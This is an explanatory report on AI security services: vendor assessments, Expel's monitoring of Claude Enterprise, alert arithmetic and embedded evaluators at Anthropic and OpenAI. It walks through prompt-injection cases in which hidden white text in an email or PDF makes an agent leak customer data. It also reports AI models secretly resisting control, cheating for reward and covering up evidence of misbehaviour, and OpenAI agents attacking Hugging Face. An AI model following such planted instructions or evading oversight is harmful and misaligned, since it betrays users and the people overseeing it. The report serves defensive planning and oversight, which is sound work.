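The EU postponed these duties in July 2026, so a seller who tells clients that they already apply is out of date. For stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, the start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reports. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, it moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. In *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the law firm White & Case advises companies to update their compliance plans to match.

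Since August 2025, the Act has separately required developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" (roughly the most capable ones) to provide cybersecurity for the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on. This may help the retailer indirectly if its supplier is one of these developers, but the duty doesn't cover how the retailer connects the model to its order database.

An agent that answers questions about parcels is probably not high-risk, but a similar agent that the retailer used to rank job applicants would be. EU data protection law already requires the retailer to secure customers' personal data appropriately, whatever software handles it.

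### How much a control is worth

Once an assessment has produced a ranked list, the client has to decide what to pay for. A common method is to compare the cost of a control with the loss it should prevent. The figures below are hypothetical.

Suppose the retailer's agent has a 10% chance each year of causing a breach, and a breach would cost $2 million. The expected loss is 10% of $2 million, or $200,000 a year. If a control costing $50,000 a year cut the chance of a breach to 2%, the expected loss would fall to $40,000 a year. The retailer would save $160,000 a year in expected losses, or $110,000 after paying for the control.

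The control breaks even when the saving equals its cost. If *p* is the yearly probability of a breach without the control, then

*p* × 0.8 × $2,000,000 = $50,000, so *p* = 3.125%.

At a probability below about 3.1%, the retailer would spend more on the control than it saved. Now suppose that the assessor can only say that the probability lies somewhere between 1% and 30%:

| Yearly probability of a breach | Expected loss without the control | Saving from the control | Saving minus the $50,000 cost |
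| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | $20,000 | $16,000 | –$34,000 |
| 3.125% | $62,500 | $50,000 | $0 |
| 10% | $200,000 | $160,000 | $110,000 |
| 30% | $600,000 | $480,000 | $430,000 |

The control could be a waste of money or an excellent purchase. The retailer can still decide by averaging over the range, but the result depends on the method. If it treats every percentage between 1 and 30 as equally likely, the average probability is 15.5% and the control gains $198,000 a year. If it treats each doubling as equally likely, so that 1% to 2% is as probable as 10% to 20%, the average is about 8.5%, the gain is about $86,000, and there is a one-in-three chance that the true probability is below the break-even point. Both calculations favour the control, but the second gain is less than half the first, and nobody can check which assumption is right.

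The other inputs are no more certain. If the control cut the probability of a breach by 20% instead of 80%, the break-even point would rise to 12.5%, and the retailer would lose money at the original estimate of 10%. The same would happen if a breach cost $500,000. The seller of the control often supplies the percentage reduction, so the client should ask how it was estimated.

### Why incident data seldom settle the probability

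The retailer can barely narrow the range with its own records, because one year without a breach is very little evidence. To show with 95% confidence that the annual probability of a breach is below 3.125%, it would need about 95 years without one, or 95 similar retailers that each went a year without one. Few other retailers have an agent with the same tools and permissions, and models change so quickly that records from two years ago describe different systems.

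Public collections of incidents can't be used to calculate how often companies running agents are breached, because they list known breaches but not the number of companies that ran agents without trouble. They also omit injections that victims never notice or report.

Test results don't translate directly into a yearly probability either. Suppose an injection works in 1% of attempts, each success causes a breach and the attempts are independent. The probability of a breach during the year is then 1% with one attempt and about 30% with 35. The whole range in the table could therefore come from not knowing how often anyone will attack. Hall and Atherton (2024) compiled practical materials for managing generative AI risk, and they list a method for estimating monetary losses from red-team and test results among the things their collection still lacks.

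More precision might not be worth much. If the probability is equally likely to fall in each doubling of its range, even knowing it perfectly would be worth about $6,800 to the retailer in the first year. That knowledge would change the decision in a third of cases, avoiding a loss of at most $34,000 each time.

An assessment can be worth far more than that if it finds a cheap remedy. If a permission check in the order lookup costs $2,000 a year and is just as effective, it breaks even at a probability of 0.125%. The retailer could add the check without settling whether the true probability is 1% or 30%. An assessor who ranks remedies should put such fixes near the top and show which recommendations depend on a doubtful estimate. The averages also ignore whether the retailer could survive a $2 million loss. A small company might reasonably pay for a control that loses money on average, as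 it does when it buys insurance.

### Who gains from the recommendations

CrowdStrike also sells products that its assessment may recommend. In its annual report for the year to January 2026, CrowdStrike says it views professional services "primarily as an opportunity to cross-sell subscriptions" to Falcon, and that customers frequently buy subscriptions when a services contract ends. The consulting services described in the report include AI red teaming and other AI security services. CrowdStrike's subscriptions were worth $5.3 billion a year in January 2026.

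*Securing AI Systems* shows how this can affect advice. For finding unapproved AI, CrowdStrike recommends several Falcon products by name, though it also suggests measures that need no product, such as rules on who may create an agent. It says Falcon AIDR, its product for monitoring AI use, detects prompt injections with "up to 99% efficacy", a figure that a footnote attributes to CrowdStrike's internal tests. CrowdStrike doesn't define "efficacy" there or give the share of harmless prompts that the product wrongly flags.

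Max Technologies, for example, charges $6,000 for its review and lets the client use Falcon AIDR for free during it, so the review doubles as a product trial. The company also offers to set up attack detection for AI agents on Falcon, starting at $82,500, nearly 14 times the price of the review. It therefore has a strong financial incentive to recommend the larger project, though the client may well need it.

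The bias is more likely to affect which remedy CrowdStrike's consultants recommend than whether their findings are true. For example, CrowdStrike would gain no subscription from a permission check that the retailer's own developers can write. The client can verify the findings itself; if the consultants report 350 unknown agents, it can check each one. Consultants who know a product well may also get more out of it.

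KPMG warns in its brochure that some or all of these services "may not be permissible for KPMG audit clients" and their affiliates. Auditors have to be independent of the companies they audit. If KPMG helped to design the controls on a system that produces financial figures, its auditors might later have to judge their colleagues' work. US rules therefore restrict the other services an audit firm may provide to its audit clients. A company that KPMG audits should ask its audit committee about the service before discussing a contract.

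This restriction protects the independence of the audit but not of the AI test. A company that KPMG doesn't audit could pay KPMG to design its AI controls, test them and monitor them around the clock, all services the firm offers in *Securing AI*. KPMG also sells assurance on AI, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *KPMG Boosts AI Trust Services with New AI Assurance Offerings*, and promotes independent assurance as a way for boards to see how trustworthy a company's AI is. Assurance from the firm that designed the controls would be worth much less to a board, even if different staff did the work.

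A client can limit these conflicts and still use either firm's expertise. It can ask the assessor to state each recommendation as a result to achieve, such as "the agent can read only the orders of the customer who is writing", and to include at least one remedy that the assessor doesn't sell. It can compare prices before buying a product from the assessor. After the repairs, it can pay someone else to repeat the attacks.

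## Expel's monitoring service for AI systems

The retailer's mailbox agent reads email from strangers every night, so the retailer may want someone to watch it continuously, as well as a one-off test or assessment. Expel, which has sold managed detection and response (MDR) for about a decade, launched a version for AI on 4 August 2026. Expel's analysts add records from AI tools to the ones they already receive from clients' laptops, login systems and cloud accounts.

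In *Expel now covers the full AI attack surface* (2026), Sarah Crone, who markets the service for Expel, calls Expel the only MDR provider that covers all of a company's AI risk. Most of what outsiders know about the service comes from her.

### Three subjects and three functions

MDR for AI covers attacks made with AI, employees' use of AI, and attacks on the client's own AI systems. Attacks made with AI include phishing emails written by a model and phone calls in a cloned voice. These attacks usually target ordinary accounts or laptops, and Crone says that Expel already detected much of this activity. Employees can create a risk without any attacker, for example by pasting customer records into an unapproved chatbot. Attacks on the client's own systems include prompt injection and the misuse of agents that have too many permissions.

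Crone (2026), in *Mapping AI detections to MITRE ATLAS*, argues that a monitoring firm has to watch all three subjects because one attack can cross between them. For example, a planted instruction may make an agent send out data through an account that nobody had listed, which looks like ordinary theft. That is a good reason to combine the records, but Expel covers the three subjects unevenly.

Expel announced three working functions. It collects records from Claude Enterprise, the version of Anthropic's Claude assistant sold to large organisations. It labels detection rules that involve AI and maps them to MITRE ATLAS. Its threat hunters, who search a client's records for attacks that set off no alert, have new searches for AI-related activity, available only to clients who buy threat hunting. Expel doesn't publish which function serves which subject, so the table is inferred from its descriptions.

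| Function | Attacks made with AI | Employees' use of AI | Attacks on the client's AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude integration | Little, unless an intruder uses a stolen Claude account | Prompts, files and settings in Claude Enterprise | Injections against Claude Enterprise assistants |
| Detection rules mapped to ATLAS | Phishing, stolen logins and data theft, seen through existing tools | Unapproved AI tools, where existing tools record them | Side effects, such as odd use of an agent's account |
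| Threat hunting | Searches for patterns typical of AI-assisted attacks | Searches for exposed data and tools | Whatever existing records show |

The right-hand column is the weakest. Crone told the trade publication MSSP Alert that Claude is the only AI platform whose records Expel collects so far (*Expel expands MDR coverage across the AI attack surface*). Expel is still planning the integrations that would supply agents' own records and cover prompt injection on other platforms. The Claude integration may not be fully available either. On 4 August Crone described it as live, but on 26 August he described it as in "early access". A buyer should ask which it is now.

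### What Claude Enterprise supplies

Expel gets its Claude records through Anthropic's Compliance API, which lets a company, or a firm it authorises, download them. Crone distinguishes a control plane, which covers who logged in, who changed a setting and which tools an assistant can reach, from a content plane, which covers what people asked and what the assistant did. Some competitors collect only control-plane records. ReliaQuest, for example, describes its Claude integration as a source of logins, administrators' actions and setting changes.

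Anthropic's Compliance API keeps records of events separate from the content of chats and files. Its activity feed lists events without their text, makes them available within a minute and keeps them for six years, according to Anthropic's *Design your compliance integration*. A key with broader permissions can also download chats and files. In August, Anthropic added transcripts from Cowork, its agent for office work, and Claude Code, its programming agent. These transcripts combine prompts, replies and tool activity with the user's verified identity, according to Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code*.

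The API returns no prompts or replies from software that calls Claude with an API key, according to Anthropic's *Compliance API FAQ*. This is the most important omission for the retailer, because developers normally build customer-service agents this way. If the retailer's agent ran on Claude, Expel's integration could show an employee asking Claude about a spreadsheet, but not a stranger's email taking over the agent. The API also leaves out Claude Code sessions that run through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud platforms.

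Even where the API supplies a transcript, it may not include the attack. Crone's example is a vendor's PDF that contains an instruction, in tiny white text, for Claude to search for credentials and summarise what it finds. In an ordinary chat, the API can return the text Claude extracted from some PDFs. In a Cowork or Claude Code transcript, a PDF can appear only as a placeholder. The transcript also cuts each tool result to 10,000 bytes (roughly four pages of English) unless the caller asks for more. An analyst could therefore see Claude search for credentials without seeing what prompted it.

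Expel also downloads the records only after the event, and an agent can send a hundred addresses to a stranger in seconds. Monitoring through the API can limit the damage and help investigators work out what happened, but it can't stop the first theft.

### One attack, from collection to recovery

Suppose the retailer hires Expel and arranges to send it the mailbox agent's own records. A complaint about a parcel then arrives with an instruction hidden in white text, and the agent emails a hundred customers' addresses to an outside account. How well anyone can respond depends on what the retailer was already recording.

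The retailer's mail server holds the original email, including the white text. The scaffolding should save the whole prompt it assembled around the email. *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, recommends recording the prompt, the reply, the retrieved documents, the tool calls, the identity behind each action and the model version. A shared session number lets an analyst match these records. The model's supplier may hold a copy of the prompt and reply, but Expel has no automatic right to it. If the scaffolding discards the assembled prompt after each call, probably nobody can recover exactly what the model received.

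The tool calls are the best evidence for detection at this stage. The scaffolding and the order database both record a hundred lookups, although the email asked about one parcel. The mail server has the message to an address that belongs to no customer. In Crone's PDF example, too, Expel looks for instruction-like text that the user never typed, followed by a tool call unrelated to the user's request. Without the prompt, Expel would see only an approved account making approved queries unusually fast.

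An analyst now has to find out where the instruction came from and which data left. The saved prompt and retrieved passages show whether the source was the email, a tampered help page or a false memory. The tool results identify the hundred customers. It is harder to identify the person who wrote to the agent, because the database log names only the agent's account. The analyst needs the session number to connect the two. All these records belong to the retailer. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre warns that without such logs it can be hard to prove what data anyone accessed. Without the logs, the retailer might have to warn every customer instead of a hundred.

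The analyst may also want to send the email to a copy of the agent and see whether it follows the instructions again. This test requires the same model version. The retailer's log records the name of the model it requested, but only the supplier knows for certain which version answered. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) points out that a supplier can update a model silently, which makes an earlier incident hard to reproduce. Even with the same version, a harmless reply wouldn't prove the email was safe, since the attack may work only some of the time.

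Dehghantanha and Homayoun also explain why the retailer, the supplier and Expel could reach different conclusions about this incident. The supplier can examine the model's internals and training data. The retailer can examine prompts, documents and tool calls, but not the model. An outside responder sees only inputs and outputs unless somebody shares more, and suppliers have no standard procedure for doing so. The retailer should settle in its contracts what information will be shared, because its staff will have little time to negotiate during an attack.

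**Containment.** An MDR analyst would usually cut an infected laptop off the network. Here the server is healthy, and the attacker is using the agent's permissions. Microsoft advises companies to prepare separate procedures for AI incidents, such as revoking the agent's credentials or isolating the model's connection. The retailer's administrators hold those credentials, so Expel can revoke them only if the retailer has given it that power. Expel's launch material doesn't list the actions its analysts can take against an agent.

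*SoK* (2026), a review of attacks on AI agents, recommends blocking outgoing traffic, freezing queued tasks and taking a snapshot of the agent's memory. Restarting the agent or clearing its memory before taking these steps may destroy the evidence. The retailer could switch off outgoing email and the order lookup, hold new messages for its human staff, and move the malicious email out of the agent's reach. Companies that use Claude Enterprise gained some controls of their own on 5 November. Digital Matters' *Claude Enterprise Security Controls* (2026) lists remote sign-out and IP allowlists, which restrict the network addresses that can connect. Neither would stop an agent that runs outside Claude Enterprise.

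**Recovery.** The retailer has to remove any false notes or planted documents, issue new credentials and compare the system prompt with the approved version. To do this, it needs to have kept its own dated copies of the memory, the document index and the prompt. Its engineers should then add the missing permission check to the order lookup, test the agent with the original email and several variations, and restore the tools one at a time. They should also ask the supplier whether the model has changed since the attack. The retailer has to do most of this work itself, partly because few AI security products cover recovery.

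Slow attacks require longer and more detailed records. An attacker might plant a false memory in March and use it in October. In *Beyond Predictable Paths*, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) gathered the views of 23 experts on how companies should report attacks on agents. They note that the EU AI Act requires logs from high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months, a period that may run out before anyone notices such an attack. They recommend recording every time an agent reads from or writes to its memory.

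Pustozerova and colleagues also found no standard for reporting security incidents in AI agents and relatively few documented attacks outside research, so investigators have little to learn from. Evoke Security (2026) launched a practice lab for investigating such incidents only in November, and calls it the first of its kind. Expel's ten years of experience should help its analysts with the stolen credentials and the database logs, but no one has worked with compromised agents for that long.

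### Coverage of 13 ATLAS tactics

Expel says its detection rules cover 13 of the 16 tactics in MITRE ATLAS, or 81%. Each tactic is a stage of an attack and includes many techniques, and Expel doesn't say how many of these its rules cover. A provider could claim to cover 13 tactics with 13 rules that each catch one version of one technique, so the 81% doesn't show what share of attacks Expel detects.

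A detection rate is the number of attacks detected divided by the number that took place. The only practical way to measure it is to carry out known attacks and count how many are detected. Coverage has a different denominator and doesn't depend on how often a rule works or how many false alerts it raises.

Research on ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue, suggests how much a coverage figure can hide. In *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?*, Virkud, Inam and colleagues examined the rules in commercial products that detect attacks on computers. When they left out rules that the sellers rated as low or medium risk, coverage of techniques fell by about half, to 25–26%. A client could ask Expel for a similar breakdown, with the number of rules for each technique and the date each rule last detected a test attack.

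Expel deserves some credit for naming the tactics it leaves out: Reconnaissance, Resource Development and AI Attack Staging. Crone calls them "structural zeros" because attackers do this work on their own machines, where a client's monitoring centre can't see it. That is true of much of the work, such as practising on a copy of a model, but MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) includes active information gathering in Reconnaissance, and anyone who probes the retailer's agent leaves traces in the retailer's logs. MITRE says attackers can do "some" AI Attack Staging techniques offline, but the tactic also includes poisoning the target model, and a company that trains its own models could watch for tampering with its training data.

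### The arithmetic of false alerts

Suppose, hypothetically, that a company's AI systems handle 1,000,000 interactions a day and that 10 of them are attacks. A detector catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless interactions. Both rates look good. The day's alerts are then:

true alerts: 10 × 0.9 = 9

false alerts: 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000

At ten minutes per alert, an analyst would need about 168 hours to review all 1,009 alerts. The client or its provider would need 21 people, each working eight hours without a break, to find nine attacks, which make up fewer than one in a hundred of the alerts.

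A hypothetical second filter keeps 80% of the true alerts and 1% of the false ones. It might check whether the agent then used a sensitive tool.

| | Detector alone | With the second filter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True alerts a day | 9 | about 7 |
| False alerts a day | about 1,000 | about 10 |
| Share of alerts that are real | 0.9% | 42% |
| Analysts' time a day | 168 hours | 2.9 hours |
| Attacks missed a day | 1 | about 3 |

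The filter cuts an unmanageable number of alerts to 17 a day, which one person can review in part of a day, but it also lowers the detection rate from 90% to 72%. A seller who quotes the 90% detection rate alongside the 17 daily alerts is combining figures from two different settings. The client needs both figures for the complete service, after every filter.

The false-positive rate affects the workload far more than the detection rate does. Raising detection from 90% to 99% would find about one more attack a day but would not reduce the thousand false alerts. For half of the detector's own alerts to be real, it could wrongly flag only about one harmless interaction in 111,000. In the best result that Perplexity's researchers reported, their new text scanner wrongly flagged 1.35% of clean web pages. At that rate, a million harmless interactions would produce 13,500 false alerts and 2,250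 hours of work every day. Web pages differ from a company's prompts, but the comparison suggests that the assumed false-positive rate of 0.1% is not pessimistic.

The retailer has the same problem on a smaller scale. If its agent answers 2,000 emails a day and all the rates are the same, the detector raises about two false alerts a day, which an analyst can check in 20 minutes. A real attack triggers an alert about once every eight weeks, after more than a hundred false ones. The analyst's time is then less of a concern than habit, since someone who has closed a hundred harmless alerts may close the next one too quickly.

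Crone told MSSP Alert that Expel's analysts "investigate every signal themselves" and that AI speeds them up without making the decision. In the hypothetical case, this could be true only of the alerts that remain after software has discarded most of them, so the analysts' work depends heavily on how well the software filters. If the second filter is a language model that reads the suspicious text, the attacker can write text aimed at it too, perhaps a line saying that the message is part of an authorised test. The Coalition for Secure AI warns that attackers may target AI tools used in investigations. A filter that checks what the agent did is harder to mislead with text. For the retailer, a good rule would be to flag any email the agent sends to someone other than the customer who wrote, because this should almost never happen in normal work.

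### Daylight, Field Effect and Cybanetix

Three other security firms announced similar services shortly before Expel did, and each has designed its service differently.

Daylight, an MDR provider, extended its service to Claude Enterprise in May 2026. According to The Next Web's *Daylight expands MDR into Claude Enterprise to address emerging AI security risks*, its analysts compare Claude's audit logs with records from login systems, cloud accounts and laptops. Daylight planned to add prompts and tool calls as AI platforms made them available. At launch, its service therefore exposed less of what employees write than Expel's, but would have had more trouble recognising an injection. For instance, analysts could see that somebody had connected a new tool to Claude, but not what a document then told Claude to do with it.

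Field Effect built its service into its MDR platform and includes it in the most complete subscription. According to Field Effect's *Secure AI Adoption* (2026), the service shows which AI tools a company's staff use, lets the company allow or block each one, and controls what those tools can access. Clients don't have to install anything new. The service suits a company that wants to find and restrict unapproved tools. Field Effect doesn't explain how it would detect that a permitted agent had started following a stranger's instructions.

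Cybanetix combines other companies' products. Noma provides AI system discovery, access control and red teaming, SentinelOne and Microsoft provide controls on what employees do, and Exabeam analyses agents' behaviour. Cybanetix adds consultants and a SOC, according to Help Net Security's *Cybanetix unveils Managed AI Service to secure users, models, and agents*. The service covers agents that companies build into their own processes, so, as described, it comes closest to what the retailer needs. But the client depends on several suppliers and should find out which of them receives its data.

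| Service | Source of the AI records | What it does beyond raising alerts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expel | Claude Enterprise activity, prompts and tool use | Investigation by analysts, with records from over 160 other integrations |
| Daylight | Claude Enterprise audit logs at launch | Investigation, with login, cloud and laptop records |
| Field Effect | Its own MDR platform | Blocks AI tools and limits what they can reach |
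| Cybanetix | Products from Noma, SentinelOne, Microsoft and Exabeam | Risk assessment, red teaming and automatic blocking |

Blocking can stop an attack before any data leaves, which Expel can't do with records that it downloads afterwards. But a false positive then blocks a harmless request, and with the hypothetical detector that would happen about a thousand times a day. Cybanetix says it can respond to an alert in under 15 minutes, which is fast for an analyst but slow compared with an AI agent. It doesn't say whether the response includes stopping the attack.

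These services make Expel's claim to be the "only" provider hard to accept. Crone told MSSP Alert that "full" coverage means covering all three subjects. Two months earlier, Cybanetix had announced a service that covered employees and companies' own agents alongside its ordinary monitoring. Proficio's *MDR for Claude AI Security* also describes monitoring for prompt injection. Unlike Daylight's and ReliaQuest's services, Expel's has analysts read prompts, which has a drawback.

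### The privacy cost of reading prompts

Expel's *MDR for AI* explains that Expel builds its detections on the prompts themselves so that analysts can see what users intended. This helps with prompt injections, but it also means that people at another company may read sensitive information. Users tell AI assistants things they wouldn't put in an email to a colleague, and a prompt may contain a customer's medical details or a question about how to complain about a manager.

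A more accurate service is also less intrusive. In the hypothetical case, an analyst who opened every alert would read about a thousand innocent conversations a day, or about ten with the second filter. A client can reduce the intrusion further by having analysts start with the tool calls and open the full text only when those look suspicious.

The Compliance API permission that lets a firm read prompts also covers chats, files and projects. Anthropic keeps chats indefinitely unless the customer sets a limit, which must be at least 30 days. A monitoring firm's downloaded copy may outlast the original, and it gives attackers another target. Pustozerova and colleagues' experts raised both data leaks and attacks on the reporting systems as risks.

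The client can see that Expel has read its records, because every request to the Compliance API creates an entry in the activity feed showing which key made it. The entry doesn't show which analyst read the records or why. Anthropic records such access by its own staff in more detail. Anthropic's *Access Transparency* describes a signed log that Anthropic can add entries to but can't remove them from without detection. A client could ask its monitoring firm for a similar log that gives the analyst's name and an alert number for each conversation opened.

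Companies can also keep the prompts to themselves. Anthropic's *Zero data retention with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards is now in beta* (2026) announced a service on 23 November that looks for sophisticated misuse of Claude and works under an agreement that Anthropic won't store the customer's data. Abdullahi's *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta* (2026) reports that the prompts and replies stay in the customer's own cloud storage and that the customer investigates the alerts. This avoids sharing what employees write with a monitoring firm, but the customer needs its own analysts. Where zero data retention is in effect, the Compliance API also omits Claude sessions on users' machines, so a service like Expel's loses some of its best evidence.

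European data protection law applies to prompts that contain personal data. A company should tell employees what it collects and who can read it, remove details that analysts don't need, and set a date for deletion. Some employees who think somebody reads everything they type may switch to a private account on an unapproved chatbot, which the company can't monitor. With the retailer's agent, Expel would read messages from customers, who wrote to a shop about a parcel and probably don't expect a security firm to see what they wrote.

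### The lack of independent tests

Independent testers have measured ordinary MDR, but none appears to have published results for Expel's MDR for AI or any rival service described here. Expel publishes neither a detection rate nor a false-positive rate. Vijilan's *Managed AI Detection & Response* advertises 99% "prompt injection detection efficacy" for a competing service, but it doesn't describe the test or give the share of harmless prompts the service flags.

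A client can run its own small test by having a red team send its agent harmless injections over several weeks, using invented customer records, without telling the analysts when. For each injection, the client would record whether an alert followed, how long it took, whether the analyst identified the cause, and whether anyone switched off the right tool. If the service caught 18 of 20, the measured rate would be 90%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 68% to 99%. More attacks would narrow the range, provided they weren't all versions of the same one.

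The false-positive rate is easier to measure, because normal work produces harmless interactions every day. The client divides the number of false alerts by the number of harmless interactions. The client should also turn off one log feed during the trial and see how long the provider takes to notice, since an attack that leaves no records will not raise an alert.

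## Outside assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI, and Gray Swan's public contests

The retailer rents the model behind its mailbox agent from a developer. Developers of the most advanced models also bring in outsiders to examine their work. The retailer mainly worries that a stranger will take control of its agent. Anthropic and OpenAI share that worry, but they also need to know whether a model might work against them when nobody is attacking it, because their own staff use new models before the public can.

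That danger became much more concrete in 2026, when OpenAI's autonomous agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In September, Anthropic and OpenAI each promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Until then, outsiders had mostly tested models through external interfaces before release, as the research organisation GovAI notes in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*. An embedded assessor can also examine how a company trains, uses and monitors its models.

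### METR at Anthropic

METR is a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had started to give a METR team employee-like access. The six team members use Anthropic's equipment and offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). They have roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, and Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues.

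Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture, as Сизов (2026) reported in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information.

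METR published its first large report from inside Anthropic on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks there, held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, but they would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

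METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers can't check most of the reasoning. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, and it published a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

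Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from this report, a much broader right than the categories of redaction it announced in October. The work began two months before that announcement, which may explain the difference. The report is therefore a poor guide to how much METR will be able to publish under the narrower rule.

METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic despite Anthropic's redactions. It reviewed the part of Anthropic's August risk report about AI that speeds up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A company would presumably prefer to keep such a judgment private, so its publication is better evidence of METR's freedom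 than the announcement was.

### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organisation has a narrower task than METR has at Anthropic. Some of their work uses checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved partway through training.

| Assessor | What it examines | Access | Publication |
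| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices across the company | Offices, laptops, internal tools and conversations with staff | No veto; redactions in narrow categories |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models secretly undermine their developers' control, and whether anyone would notice | Selected models, checkpoints, training data, monitoring records and researchers | Two reports; redaction of confidential information |
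| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and the systems that monitor models | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Independent, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |
| Transluce at OpenAI | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | A handful of models with their written reasoning, selected tests and past transcripts | Redaction of non-public information; nothing on internal-only models |
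| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Model internals, through Goodfire's own software | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some lessons made public |

Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding the results a developer wants. It can also teach a model to get the reward by cheating, so METR will search OpenAI's largest training run for misbehaviour that the company's tests and monitors missed. METR can choose what to prioritise within that run but cannot choose a different one.

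Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will assess four claims: that training didn't reward models for subverting control, that demanding tests don't bring out such behaviour, that models haven't tried it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. A claim in this form is useful because one good counterexample can refute it.

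Apollo is under an unusual restriction when it reports what it learns in interviews. It can publish an engineer's statement that a monitoring system was switched off for a week, for example, only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it another way, such as from logs. Apollo's terms, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), also let Apollo tell readers when OpenAI declines to confirm something and how that limits Apollo's conclusions. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable.

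Transluce's assessment is the shortest, at six weeks from early December. The non-profit explains in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that it can examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but can't publish results about it. This is a serious restriction because outsiders can test released models themselves but have no other source of information about an internal one. The unredacted findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce can also raise disputes over access with the committee. Transluce will publish a list of the access it requested and what OpenAI refused.

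OpenAI can also ask its outside assessors to wait before publishing so that it has time to fix what they find, under principles it announced in September (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Security researchers commonly accept such delays when a finding would help an attacker, such as a way around a monitoring system. The need for a delay is less clear when assessors find that training rewarded deception, because outsiders mostly can't exploit that.

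These arrangements fall short of the access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September. Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem free to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI hasn't pre-approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must inform OpenAI before they discuss anything of substance, which may discourage the employees with the most to report. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

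Mowshowitz thinks that OpenAI chose good partners and deserves credit for inviting them voluntarily, but that the programme falls short of Altman's promise. That seems fair, though a narrow assessment can still answer its own question well, provided nobody presents the result as a verdict on the whole company.

### Who pays the assessors

METR takes no money from AI companies, though it makes "significant" use of free access to their models. It also refuses donations from employees of the leading developers. Foundations and other donors support it, and in August it reported commitments of around $71 million over the previous six months. Transluce takes no payment for its pilot either, but OpenAI covers computing costs and provides devices and a workspace.

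Both arrangements fit the conditions in AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter that more than 100 researchers and others signed in September. The signatories ask that assessors keep full editorial control, have no other significant business with the developer, and accept no reward that depends on their findings.

Goodfire is harder to classify. The company specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and the main readers of its findings will be the OpenAI researchers who want to improve the model. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire's findings could greatly improve a model without giving the public an independent account of it.

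At Anthropic, a similar doubt applies to Accenture, a consultancy that helps companies and governments use AI. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will test models and their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to spend at least $1 billion over five years building capacity for such work, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). With that much at stake in one relationship, Accenture resembles CrowdStrike and KPMG more than METR, and it may struggle to meet the letter's condition about other business. Anthropic gives its other evaluators less access and more limited publication rights than it gives METR.

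### What concerns security and what concerns the model

Most of this work is about a model's own behaviour. Apollo looks for models that secretly resist control, Transluce checks the tests for deception, and Goodfire studies what a model learns in training. None of the three examines whether a criminal could break into OpenAI. METR's November report on Anthropic instead covers how fast AI is improving, which affects how much time a company has to prepare for problems with both behaviour and security.

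An AI agent inside a company holds credentials and can run code, so a misbehaving one poses much the same problem as a dishonest employee. The company needs logs that the agent can't alter, alerts it can't avoid, and limits on what it can reach. METR argued in October that developers should treat the tools that record agents' actions as critical to security, because AI systems have started to cover up evidence of misbehaviour.

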